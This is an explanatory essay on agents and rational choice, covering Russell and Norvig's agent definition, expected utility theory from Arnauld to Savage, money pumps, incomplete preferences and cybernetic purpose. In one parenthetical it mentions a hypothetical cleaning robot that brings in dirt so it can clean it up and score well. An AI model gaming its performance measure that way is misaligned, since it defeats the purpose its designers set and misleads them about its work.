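# What an agent is: systems that act on their perceptions to meet objectives, and how far people fit the definition

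## What an agent is, and how a person fits the definition

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the agent the central technical concept of the field. An agent in this sense need not act on someone else's behalf, as an estate agent does. It can be a person, a robot, a program or a company, and Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, adds nations and thermostats. A rational agent takes the action with the best expected result, given what it has perceived and what it knew beforehand.

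The idea started out as an account of people. In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, Russell says that AI borrowed a definition of human intelligence that was widely accepted in the 1950s, which held that people are intelligent to the extent that they can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. McCarty (2021) quotes the passage in *tracking an unattributed quotation*, a post to a scholarly mailing list. AI researchers applied the definition to machines instead of people. Applying the AI definition to a person therefore returns it to its original subject, though in a more exact form.

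### The parts, and where a person has them

The standard definition of an agent comes from Russell and Norvig (1995). *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on it through effectors. A person has eyes, ears and other organs as sensors, and hands, legs, a mouth and other body parts as effectors. A robot has cameras as sensors and motors as effectors. A program may have only strings of bits as input and output.

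A percept is what an agent's sensors deliver at one moment. For someone standing at a kerb, that includes the light on both retinas, the traffic noise, the pressure of a shoe and the smell of exhaust, most of which the person never notices. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the human senses take in about 10⁹ bits per second and that human behaviour puts out about 10. Both figures are uncertain. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, describes the output figure as contested and reports an older table that gives 10⁷ bits per second for vision, 10⁶ for touch and less for the other senses, a total roughly a hundredth of Zheng and Meister's. On any of these estimates, people take in far more information than they express in behaviour.

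The percept sequence is everything the agent has perceived so far, which for a person means a lifetime of perception. At Zheng and Meister's rate, eighty years of sixteen-hour days come to about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ bits of sensory input, while the behaviour of the same eighty years would fit into about two gigabytes. Nobody stores all of that input, and an agent does not have to. Russell and Norvig point out that the program inside an agent receives one percept at a time and keeps whatever memory it needs, and that a complete record is infeasible in complex settings. A person of forty acts on what remains of forty years of perception, which is mostly habits and skills plus some memories.

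Actions are whatever the agent can do to its environment: taking a step, gripping a rail, saying a sentence. Turning the head also counts. The environment is what the agent deals with, including other agents, who are usually the hardest part for most people.

The objective fits people less well. Russell and Norvig use a performance measure, a standard of success that an outside observer applies to the agent's behaviour. For a cleaning robot, the measure might be the dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift, perhaps less something for noise and electricity. (They warn in a footnote that a clever robot would then bring in a load of dirt every morning and clean it up.) They considered asking the agent how satisfied it is but decided against it, partly because humans are notorious for "sour grapes", or saying they never really wanted what they failed to get. An outside standard works for a robot,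 which has a designer, but people have no designer. A parent, an employer and an economist could each apply a different measure to the same person's day and reach different verdicts, and the person might reject all of them. In 2022, Russell restated rational action as action that one can expect to achieve one's *own* objectives, which moves the standard from the observer to the agent. Both usages are current, so whether someone has acted irrationally can depend on which one the speaker means.

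### The formal skeleton

The mathematics is short. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, let time run in steps, t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. O is the set of percepts the agent could receive at any step and A the set of actions it could take. Oᵗ stands for a history of percepts up to step t. The agent function is then

f: Oᵗ → A

which assigns one action to every possible history. The environment has a set of possible states, a starting state X(0), and two rules of its own:

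- The transition function, X(t+1) = fₑ(A(t), X(t)), gives the next state from the present state and the agent's action.
- The perceptual filter, O(t) = fₚ(X(t)), gives the percept that the present state produces in the agent.

The agent receives only what the filter lets through, not X itself, and very different states can produce the same percept. In Russell and Norvig's example, a driver who isn't looking in the mirror has the same percept whether the next lane is empty or has a car in it, although changing lanes is safe only if it is empty.

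Suppose a pedestrian at a kerb is facing a shop across the road while a truck approaches from the left. The state X(0) includes the truck and the direction of the pedestrian's head, but the filter passes on only the shop. If the agent function maps that percept to "turn left", the transition function produces a new state in which the head has turned and the truck is some metres nearer. The filter now passes on the truck, and the agent function maps the two-step history, shop followed by truck, to "wait". This example is deterministic and treats time as discrete, but Russell and Subramanian note that one can relax both simplifications, though the notation becomes messier.

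The agent function is abstract and amounts to an enormous table of what the agent would do after every possible percept sequence. Russell and Norvig put the table for chess at about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. A person's table would list what they would do now after every life they might have led so far. Russell and Norvig write that an observer can, in principle, discover an agent's table by trying every percept sequence and recording the response. An observer could start doing this with a pocket calculator, but can't test a person twice from the same history, and so sees only one path through the person's table and has to infer the rest.

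The agent program is the physical procedure, running in a computer or a brain, that produces the table. Russell and Norvig illustrate the difference between the table and the program with the square-root key on a calculator. A table of square roots accurate to fifteen digits would be very long, but a few lines of code implement the same function. In a person, the program is whatever the brain does, and two researchers could agree on every action the person would take but disagree entirely about how the brain produces those actions.

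The basic definition of an agent does not require thought. Russell and Subramanian are concerned first with what an agent does, and treat whether it thinks as a separate question. This makes the definition easy to use in other fields. *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* (2026), a physics paper, uses Russell and Norvig's definition to determine which systems in a quantum experiment are observers. A system qualifies if it receives information from its environment and acts on that information.

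### Rational without being all-knowing

So far nothing distinguishes a good agent from a bad one. Russell and Subramanian add a function U that gives a number, a utility, to each complete history of states. (The reasons for expecting a single number to capture what someone wants came from economics and mathematics, well before AI.) An agent function f is worth as much in an environment E as the history it brings about there. If several environments are possible, with probabilities p(E), its worth is the average:

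V(f) = Σ p(E) × V(f, E)

A perfectly rational agent is one whose agent function makes this average as high as possible.

Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook states the same idea in words. It says that what is rational at a given time depends on four things: the performance measure, the percept sequence to date, what the agent knows about the environment, and the actions it can perform. The list leaves out the actual outcome, and Russell and Norvig use an example to explain why. A man walking along the Champs-Élysées sees an old friend across the street. There is no traffic and he has nothing else to do, so he starts to cross. A cargo door falls off an airliner at 33,000 feet and crushes him. Russell and Norvig don't think he was irrational to cross, because he could not have foreseen the door and most such crossings go well. A pedestrian with a radar that detects falling doors, or a steel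 cage that deflects them, would survive more often but would not be any more rational.

Their reason is partly that no designer could build an agent that always does what turns out best, since that would require knowing the future. An agent can be judged only by what it could perceive and do.

Under this definition, a person who steps into a busy road without looking still acts irrationally, even though they haven't perceived the oncoming truck. Russell and Norvig raise the objection that the definition is too lenient here, and give two answers. Crossing without looking is too risky even on the information the pedestrian has, and a rational agent would have looked first.

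We can make both answers precise with some invented numbers. Suppose the probability of a truck is 0.01. Crossing safely is worth 1, being hit −1000 and waiting 0. Looking subtracts 0.1 for the delay and always reveals a truck if there is one.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Cross without looking | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1000) | −9.01 |
| Stay on the kerb | 0 | 0 |
| Look, then cross only if the road is clear | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 − 0.1 | 0.89 |

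In the terms of the formula, there are two possible environments, one with a truck and one without, and each row is an agent function. Crossing without looking has a worse expected result than never crossing, even though it succeeds ninety-nine times in a hundred. Looking is valuable only because it lets the next action differ between the two environments, and this pedestrian should be willing to give up anything up to 0.99 in utility to do it. Gathering information is a rational act like any other, with drawbacks and an expected benefit.

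Looking is not worthwhile when the chance of a truck is below one in 10,000, as it might be on a farm track. The loss from looking is then greater than the expected loss it prevents, so crossing without looking is the best choice. The falling door is an extreme case. If its probability is one in a billion, a glance at the sky loses 0.1 to prevent an expected loss of about a millionth. The man on the Champs-Élysées was therefore right to look left without also looking up.

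The values in the table also depend on perfect eyesight. If the pedestrian looks but misses one truck in a hundred, looking and then crossing is worth 0.79. If they miss one in ten, the value drops to −0.11 and they should stay put. Models of real pedestrians have to account for imperfect eyesight. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (Wang, Dogar and Markkula, 2025) simulates pedestrians who choose where to look and whose estimate of a car's position depends on its distance and on where they are looking. The paper compares four versions of its model with recordings from a real crossing without signals. The version with human-like limits on both vision and movement was the most realistic.

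Deciding also takes time, which the table leaves out. A pedestrian who finished the calculation after stepping off the kerb would have the right answer too late. Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments, because the world keeps changing while they calculate.

### Three claims about people

Three different claims are easy to confuse: that people can be described as agents, that they choose as rational agents would, and that they ought to choose that way. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of another AI textbook, lists prior knowledge, history, goals or preferences, and abilities as the things an agent's behaviour depends on. Russell and Norvig give nearly the same four items as the things *rational* behaviour depends on, so a reader who moves from one book to the other can shift from describing behaviour to evaluating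 it without noticing.

There is little doubt that people can be described as agents, because the definition excludes so little. Russell and Norvig offer the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems" and do not mean it to sort the world into agents and everything else. They give the example of a clock, which can be regarded as an agent that has no percepts and nearly always does the right thing. The other textbook attributes preferences to a thermostat, and treats whether a dog has purposes as a modelling assumption that suits some applications and not others. It remains an open question whether describing a person as an agent predicts anything that a plainer description would miss.

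We can test whether people choose as rational agents would only after specifying their objective, what they know and which actions are available. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) did this for road crossing in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*. They used data from 20 people who stood at a virtual road in a headset and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. Cars approached at about 25 or 50 kilometres per hour, starting between 2.3 and 6.9 seconds away. Earlier researchers had found that when two cars are the same number of seconds away, people cross more readily in front of the faster one, and had called this a bias. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues trained a simulated pedestrian, by trial and error, to do as well as it could with noisy vision. It showed the same tendency, so this may be a sensible adaptation to imperfect eyesight.

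This is decent evidence, but the researchers had to assume what their pedestrian wanted, including a dislike of objects that loom larger as they approach. Their method also lets both the rewards and the visual noise vary from one person to the next. With that much freedom, a good fit means that people behave like a rational agent with that eyesight and those dislikes, though it is weaker evidence that people have either.

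Such experiments do not settle whether people *ought* to choose this way. The advice to look before crossing can be sound even if some people ignore it, and pedestrians may value a saved second too much even if a model fits their behavior well. The definition also allows any objective, so a burglar who looks both ways on the way to a break-in meets it as fully as a nurse who does so on the way to a night shift. Anyone who holds that people ought to be rational in this sense must either add an account of what they ought to want or settle for advice of the form "if you want X, do Y".

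## Rational action before computers: from Aristotle to expected utility

Advice of the form "if you want X, do Y" has a long history. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in the fourth century BC, that "we deliberate not about ends but about means". In his examples, a doctor takes it for granted that he should heal, and an orator that he should persuade, and each deliberates only about how to do it. Russell traces AI's intellectual ancestry back to this passage and draws his own definition of rational action from it.

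In Aristotle's account of deliberation, a person starts from the end and asks what would bring it about. If several means would work, they look for the easiest and best. If only one would, they ask how to bring that about, and work backwards until they reach something they can do now. He compares this to analysing a construction in geometry, where the last step found is the first one to carry out. Someone who needs money and finds no way to get it gives up the search. Perception supplies the particular facts, such as whether this thing is bread, and deliberation has to stop somewhere or it would go on for ever.

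AI adopted only part of Aristotle's account. He held that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose, because he defined choice as a desire reached by deliberation. By that standard, a thermostat is far from being an agent, and much of what an adult does at a kerb would not count as choice either. Aristotle also thought that good choice requires right desire as well as true reasoning, and that people with practical wisdom deliberate well about the good life in general, not only about means. This is in slight tension with his example of the doctor, who never deliberates about whether to heal.

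Aristotle knew that people deliberate when the outcome is unclear, and he remarked that navigation calls for more deliberation than gymnastics because it is less exactly worked out. But he had no rule for calculating whether a likely small gain is better than an unlikely large one.

### Weighing outcomes by their probability

*Logic, or the Art of Thinking*, which the French theologian Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole published anonymously in 1662, argues that to decide what to do, one must consider both how good or bad an outcome is and how probable it is, and weigh the two in proportion. This rule appears in the closing chapters, which deal with probability and which Blaise Pascal may have written. The book complains that people who hope for a gain or fear a harm consider only its size. For example, a princess who had heard of people crushed by a falling roof would not enter any house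 until someone had inspected the roof.

Its example is a game in which ten players stake a crown each and one of them takes everything. Each player can win nine crowns or lose one, but is nine times as likely to lose:

1/10 × 9 − 9/10 × 1 = 0

The game is therefore fair. If an organiser keeps a tenth of the fund, as lotteries usually did, the winner's profit drops to eight crowns and players lose a tenth of a crown on average. Arnauld and Nicole thought lotteries unjust for this reason. They also applied the rule to people who dread thunder. They estimated that lightning kills at most one person in two million, so the fear is out of all proportion to the danger.

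The last page makes an exception for eternal life. Eternal life is an infinite good, which no finite good can equal, so even the smallest improvement in one's chance of it is worth more than all worldly happiness put together.

### Bernoulli's utility

The rule of 1662 averages the money a gamble might pay, which implies that the gamble has the same value for everyone. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli rejected this in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954). He imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing with equal probability, for an average of 10,000. Bernoulli thought the poor man could sensibly sell the ticket for 9,000, but a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. He therefore proposed averaging utility, the value of the money to the person who receives it, instead of the money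 itself.

He still needed to say how utility depends on money. His hypothesis was that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already has. If x is a person's wealth, a small increase dx adds utility dy = b × dx/x, where b is a constant. Adding up these small steps from a starting wealth a gives

y = b log(x/a)

On this curve, going from 100 to 200 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

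Suppose someone with 100 is offered an even chance to win 60 or lose 50. They would end up with either 160 or 50, an average of 105, so in money the gamble gains 5. The average utility is different:

½ log 160 + ½ log 50 = log √(160 × 50) ≈ log 89.4

Taking the gamble is worth the same to them as having 89.4 for certain, so they decline it and keep their 100. A person with 1,000 would value the same gamble at about 1,003.5 and accept it. The gamble is worth taking only for someone with more than 300, and a person with exactly 300 would be indifferent.

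This explains why insurance can benefit both sides. In Bernoulli's example, a merchant in St Petersburg is waiting for a cargo worth 10,000 rubles, on a route where five ships in a hundred sink. The average loss is 500 rubles, but the insurer charges 800, which the merchant considers outrageous. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should still buy the insurance if he has less than 5,043 rubles besides the cargo, and that it makes sense for the insurer to offer it if the insurer has more than 14,243 rubles.

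Bernoulli acknowledged that the logarithm does not fit everyone. A rich prisoner who needs another 2,000 ducats to buy his freedom may value them more than a poorer man would, but Bernoulli set such cases aside as rare. More seriously, he gave no argument for averaging utilities instead of, say, giving extra weight to the worst possible outcome, and it took two more centuries for anyone to provide one.

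### The theorem of 1944

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern reversed the order of explanation. They started from a person's preferences among lotteries and asked what those preferences must be like for a utility function to exist. A lottery here is any set of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and its prizes can themselves be lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents the result with four axioms:

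- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a person who likes B at least as much as A still does so after mixing each of them with the same chance of a third thing, C.

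The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign each outcome a number u, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The gamble above illustrates the proof. Its best outcome is 160 and its worst is 50. By continuity, there is some probability p for which the person finds 100 for certain just as good as a gamble that gives 160 with probability p and 50 otherwise. If p is 0.6, the utility of 100 is defined as 0.6. Defining the utility of every other outcome in the same way gives 160 a utility of 1 and 50 a utility of 0. Independence guarantees that people prefer a larger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one, so each outcome has only one utility.

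We can swap each prize in any lottery for the best-or-worst lottery that the person finds equally good. Independence implies that the person finds the resulting lottery as good as the original. The new lottery can end only in the best outcome or the worst, and its chance of the best is the sum of each original prize's probability times its utility. That sum is the original lottery's expected utility, so a person who prefers a higher chance of the best outcome prefers higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms.

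This person values keeping 100 as much as a 0.6 chance of 160, so they decline the even gamble, which gives only a 0.5 chance. Bernoulli's logarithm would give 0.596 instead of 0.6, but the theorem doesn't require utility to be logarithmic. Someone who assigns 100 a utility of 0.4 will take the gamble and can also satisfy the axioms.

The utilities are unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person likes a holiday in Bangkok exactly as much as a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. We can score Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff as 0, ¾ and 1, or as 1, 4 and 5. On both scales the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, and that ratio reflects the person's preferences. Calling Cardiff "five times as good" as Amsterdam is meaningless,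 because that ratio depends on where we put the zero. We also can't use these utilities to compare how much different people like an outcome. Two travellers can have identical preferences even if one would love Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least.

Arnauld and Nicole's view of salvation violates continuity, because no lottery with any chance of salvation could be merely as good as a worldly pleasure. Bernoulli's curve also violates it if ruin is among the outcomes, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. He accordingly called anyone who risks his whole fortune a simpleton, however much he might win. Many people also feel that no chance of death is worth taking for ten dollars. The encyclopedia argues that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped. People's judgements about what they would never risk are poor evidence of how they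 rank very small risks.

Independence has had a harder time, and experiments since 1953 have found people breaking it regularly.

### Getting probabilities out of choices

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities are given, as they are in roulette, but in most decisions they are not. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit may have good weather statistics but still has to judge whether they apply that day.

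The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had proposed in 1926 that a person's choices can reveal their probabilities as well as their utilities. Suppose we offer someone a prize if it rains tomorrow, or the same prize if a fair coin lands heads. If they would rather bet on rain, they presumably think rain more likely than heads. We can measure their probability of rain by replacing the coin with a draw from an urn of 100 balls. If 30 of the balls are red and the person doesn't mind whether they bet on rain or on drawing a red ball, their probability of rain is 0.3.

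Ramsey never gave a full proof that this works in general. The statistician Leonard Savage did in 1954, with different axioms. Savage separated states of the world, which the person cannot control, from outcomes, which the person cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for example, gives a pleasant walk if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. Savage put six conditions on preferences among acts:

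- P1: they are complete and transitive.
- P2, the sure-thing principle: in comparing two acts, the person ignores any state in which both lead to the same outcome.
- P3: which of two outcomes the person prefers does not depend on the state.
- P4: which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: the person is not indifferent between everything.
- P6: it is always possible to divide the states finely enough that changing what happens in any one part does not reverse a strict preference.

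Anyone who meets all six conditions acts as if they had a single probability function P and a utility function u, and ranks each act f by

U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

where the sum runs over the states s. The probability of a truck and the badness of being hit, which a modeller of road crossing has to assume, would both follow from the pedestrian's own preferences, if the pedestrian had enough of them.

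Savage's conditions are demanding. A person must have preferences among all possible pairings of states with outcomes, including absurd ones. If "drinking lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, some act must produce it on a cold day. Acts also must not affect the probabilities of the states. A smoker deciding whether to quit therefore can't treat "I live to eighty" as a state, although that is the obvious thing to wonder about. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed both requirements in 1965 by making the probabilities depend on the act. But in his version, preferences no longer determine a single set of probabilities, which may be why economists have largely ignored it.

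### The money pump

So far these axioms are only conditions that a person might or might not meet. Their defenders also hold that people *ought* to meet them, and the best-known argument for this concerns transitivity. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a professor in 1955 who has three possible contracts:

- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
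- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

The professor prefers contract A to B and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige is worth slightly lower pay. But C pays so much more than A that the professor prefers C to A. Starting with A, the professor pays the dean $20 to switch to C, another $20 to switch to B, and another $20 to switch back to A. The professor is now $60 poorer with the same contract as before, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

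One objection is that a professor who foresaw these trades would stop partway. If they know they will later pay to swap B for A, then accepting B means ending up with A and less money. They would rather have C, so they make the first swap, refuse the second and keep C.

Gustafsson answers with a different sequence. The professor again holds A and knows the whole sequence in advance. The dean first offers to end the talks at once for $20, leaving the professor with A. If the professor refuses, the dean offers B in exchange for A, and if they refuse that too, C in exchange for A. Refusing everything would keep A for free. A professor with foresight reasons from the last offer back to the first:

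| Offer | Accepting leads to | Refusing leads to | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last: swap A for C | C | A | Accept |
| Middle: swap A for B | B | C, through the last offer | Accept |
| First: pay $20 and keep A | A minus $20 | B, through the middle offer | Accept |

The professor pays for something they already had, and here foresight leads them to do it. Such a dean is unlikely to exist, but that matters little, because the argument is against a set of preferences that can lead someone to do worse by their own standards even when they know fully what is coming.

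The argument is strongest against outright cycles. Transitivity also excludes milder patterns, such as being indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, while preferring C to A. To cover those, Gustafsson must also assume that any small loss is enough to break an indifference. Every version of the argument also assumes that only the options still open matter at each step. Someone who could make a plan and stick to it would refuse all three offers and keep A.

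### When a person cannot compare

Completeness is harder to defend. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the mathematician Robert Aumann called it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, inaccurate about real people and hard to accept even as an ideal. He showed that without it, there is still a utility function that gives the higher number to whichever option a person prefers. But a higher number no longer implies a preference, since the person may have no view, and the same preferences can fit functions that differ in more than their zero and unit.

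Someone can fail to rank two outcomes, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, without finding them equally good. Improving one option slightly can test for the difference. Suppose a person cannot choose between a job in Oslo and a job in Lisbon. If they were indifferent, an extra 500 a year in salary would make them prefer Oslo. If they still cannot choose after the rise, they have a gap in their preferences.

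Economists have a short reply: if preference just means what a person chooses, completeness is automatic, because the person will end up doing something. This reply has an awkward consequence. A person with a gap may pick Oslo on Monday and Lisbon on Tuesday, and an observer who assumes complete preferences will put that down to error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a version of this for a machine that learns what a human wants. A human who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look less than fully rational to the machine. The case is a common one, since developers often train language models on forced choices between two answers, with no way for the person to say that they can't compare them. (The same paper also gives up continuity, so that an instruction to shut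 down outranks any amount of success at a task. This gives the instruction the place that salvation has in Arnauld and Nicole.)

Jeffrey offered a compromise that most decision theorists accept. A person may have gaps in their preferences, provided that they could fill them in without violating the other axioms. Each way of filling them in gives a utility function, so we can describe the person with a set of functions. We then say that they prefer one option to another only when every function in the set assigns the first a higher utility.

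Gustafsson goes further and argues that gaps in preferences also expose people to exploitation. Suppose the person starts with the better-paid Oslo job. They may swap it for Lisbon, because they prefer neither, and then swap Lisbon for the Oslo job without the extra 500 for the same reason. They now have the job they started with, but earn 500 a year less. They don't have to make either swap, though, and a cautious person can avoid the loss by refusing to give up an option when doing so might lead to something worse and cannot lead to anything better. Gustafsson then constructs a sequence of four offers in which following this cautious rule leads the person to pay at the start.

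That last construction works only if people ignore what they have already turned down. A person who says "I gave up Oslo with the extra 500, so I won't now take Oslo without it" avoids the loss. Gustafsson considers this the sunk-cost fallacy, because the better offer is gone and should no longer matter. It seems less of a mistake than that, since remembering the earlier offer protects the person from a loss without making them give up anything they prefer. The case for completeness is therefore much weaker than the case against cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) still lists goods that people cannot compare among the four major challenges to expected utility, along with infinite values, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

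### What a utility function leaves open

A person who satisfies every axiom need not have any utilities in their head. The theorem shows that they choose as if they were calculating expected utility, and Russell writes that such a person "can be viewed as" having a utility function. For example, Bernoulli also stated his rule without logarithms, as multiplying the possible final fortunes together and taking a root. A person who multiplies 160 by 50, takes the square root and compares the answer with 100 will make the same choice as a person who averages logarithms, and so will someone who has learned from experience which bets to refuse. We cannot tell from their choices alone which of these they are doing.

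The same caution applies to beliefs. A person who cared about nothing could still think rain more likely than snow, but they would have no preference between bets, so Savage's method would yield no probabilities for them.

The axioms allow any consistent aims, as AI's definition of a rational agent does, and so leave out Aristotle's demand that the desire be right. They are nearly as permissive about beliefs. The princess who feared falling roofs meets Savage's conditions if she really thinks collapse is likely and acts consistently on that belief. Arnauld and Nicole could tell her that she had the odds wrong because they were counting how often such accidents happen, which Savage's axioms don't take into account.

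Another difficulty is deciding what counts as an outcome. Suppose the professor with the three contracts says that a full professorship is a different outcome if it comes after turning down more money. The cycle then disappears. Anyone can escape any charge of inconsistency by distinguishing outcomes in this way, and an axiom that no behaviour could violate has no content.

Sometimes, though, the finer description is right. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, and winning nothing may be worse for someone who has just turned down a sure prize. Gustafsson's solution is to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when a rational person must be indifferent between them. The axioms then rule out some preferences again, but applying them requires a judgement about ends, because someone has to decide which differences a rational person may care about.

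Philosophers disagree about how far redescription can go. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Lara Buchak argues that people can rationally give weight to risk itself as well as to the average, and that expected utility theory cannot represent their preferences. Richard Pettigrew replies that it can. Whether such people are counterexamples to the theory therefore depends partly on how one describes what they get, so anyone testing whether people maximise expected utility has to settle the list of outcomes before looking at the choices.

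## Purposeful machines and limited minds, 1943–1956

Aristotle counted an act as a choice only if deliberation came before it, and Savage's theorem describes someone with a preference between any two possible acts. Two lines of work between 1943 and 1956 relaxed these requirements. One attributed purposes to machines that do not deliberate, and the other described people who have purposes but lack the knowledge and calculating power to maximise anything.

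### Purpose as the correction of error

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between how things are and how they are meant to be.

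Together with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they turned this into a definition. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal. By a goal they mean a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. They were most interested in purposeful behaviour that works by negative feedback, where the remaining error controls what the object does next. A target-seeking torpedo is their example. A clock does not qualify, because its movement is orderly but has no final condition. (Russell and Norvig's later definition of an agent is looser here, since it lets the clock in.)

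The definition also covers people. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses the goal, not which muscles to contract. The movement follows from the goal and is corrected along the way according to how far the glass still has to go.

Engineers had used feedback for a long time. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes a water clock from the third century BC that kept its water level steady in much the same way as a modern toilet tank. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, points out that American philosophers and psychologists had already compared purposeful behaviour to thermostats. The 1943 paper does not mention thermostats, but Wiener, in *Cybernetics*, used one as an example five years later. With invented temperatures, it works like this:

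1. Someone sets the thermostat to 20 degrees.
2. The room is at 17, so the reading is 3 degrees below the setting.
3. This difference makes the device open the furnace damper or increase the flow of oil.
4. The room warms up, which changes the next reading.
5. Once the reading passes 20, the device closes the damper or cuts the oil, and the room starts to cool until step 3 happens again.

The thermostat moves the damper in response to the present difference between the temperature reading and the setting. It responds in the same way whether the room is cold because of an open window or a frosty night. Its behavior can therefore be explained by its purpose without supposing that the future temperature causes the damper to move now, which was the traditional worry about such explanations.

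Feedback can also go wrong, and the way it does so was the most striking evidence that people and machines have something in common here. Suppose a hand is 8 centimetres short of a glass, and each correction moves it by k times the error. The new error is then (1 − k) times the old one:

| Size of correction | Successive errors, in centimetres |
|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| k = 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 |
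| k = 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 |

With k = 1.5, the hand overshoots but settles down, while with k = 2.5 each swing is larger than the one before. A badly designed thermostat can make the temperature of a house swing in the same way. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed similar swings in some patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. These patients seem normal at rest, but when they carry a glass of water to their mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The resemblance does not prove this, but it gave physiologists a specific idea to test.

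A thermostat only reacts, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be. Rosenblueth and colleagues called the cat's behavior first-order prediction. Hitting a moving target with a stone is second-order, since the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. They thought people might differ from other mammals partly in how many orders of prediction they can manage.

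### Does this make everything purposeful?

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definition was far too broad. *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950) points out that even a perfectly still object "behaves" in the 1943 sense if things move around it, because its relation to its surroundings changes. The definition of a goal has a similar problem, since anything that comes to rest ends up in some definite relation to something else. A runaway car that hits a tree has reached a definite relation to the tree, but nobody thinks that hitting the tree was the car's goal.

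Feedback seems to solve this, because a target-seeking torpedo turns when its target does, whereas the car would have stayed on the same path if we had moved the tree. Taylor's counterexample was a torpedo that a ship pulls towards itself by a cable attached to the torpedo's nose. This torpedo also turns when the ship turns, and the cable corrects it whenever it strays. Taylor also argued that we cannot say which outcome of a machine's behaviour is its goal without referring to people's purposes. We say that a thermostat aims at 20 degrees, and not at burning oil, because we know why someone installed it.

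Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. They asked the reader to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what difference it makes to the analysis whether a person is driving or the car has mechanical sense organs and controls. If we attribute a purpose based on how the car moves, we have to do so in both cases.

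They also widened their definition. Nahas notes that in their reply they count some passive objects as purposeful, such as a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel. In 1943, they could have excluded the towed torpedo on the grounds that its energy comes from the ship. After 1950, they could no longer give that answer. In effect, they accepted that a great many things are purposeful and denied that this was a problem.

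In a rejoinder, Taylor said the missing elements of purposeful behaviour were a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour would bring it about, though neither had to be conscious. He also observed that people don't have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do.

The philosopher Hans Jonas later objected that the definition has no room for failure, a problem that seems harder to answer. The patient who spills the water has failed, because they wanted to drink. But if the goal is the final condition that the movement reaches, then the goal was a wet floor. Pointing out that arms usually bring glasses to mouths doesn't solve the problem, because that is a fact about other arms. Likewise, a broken thermostat fails by its owner's standard, and nothing in its own behaviour supplies another. The 1943 definition describes a kind of control well and explains how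 a machine can pursue a goal that someone has given it, but it doesn't explain what makes a goal the machine's own.

### What maximising would take

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon, who worked on how organisations make decisions, was sure that people have goals but doubted that they could pursue them in the way economists assumed. To maximise expected utility, a person would have to foresee every outcome of every option and give each one a probability and a value.

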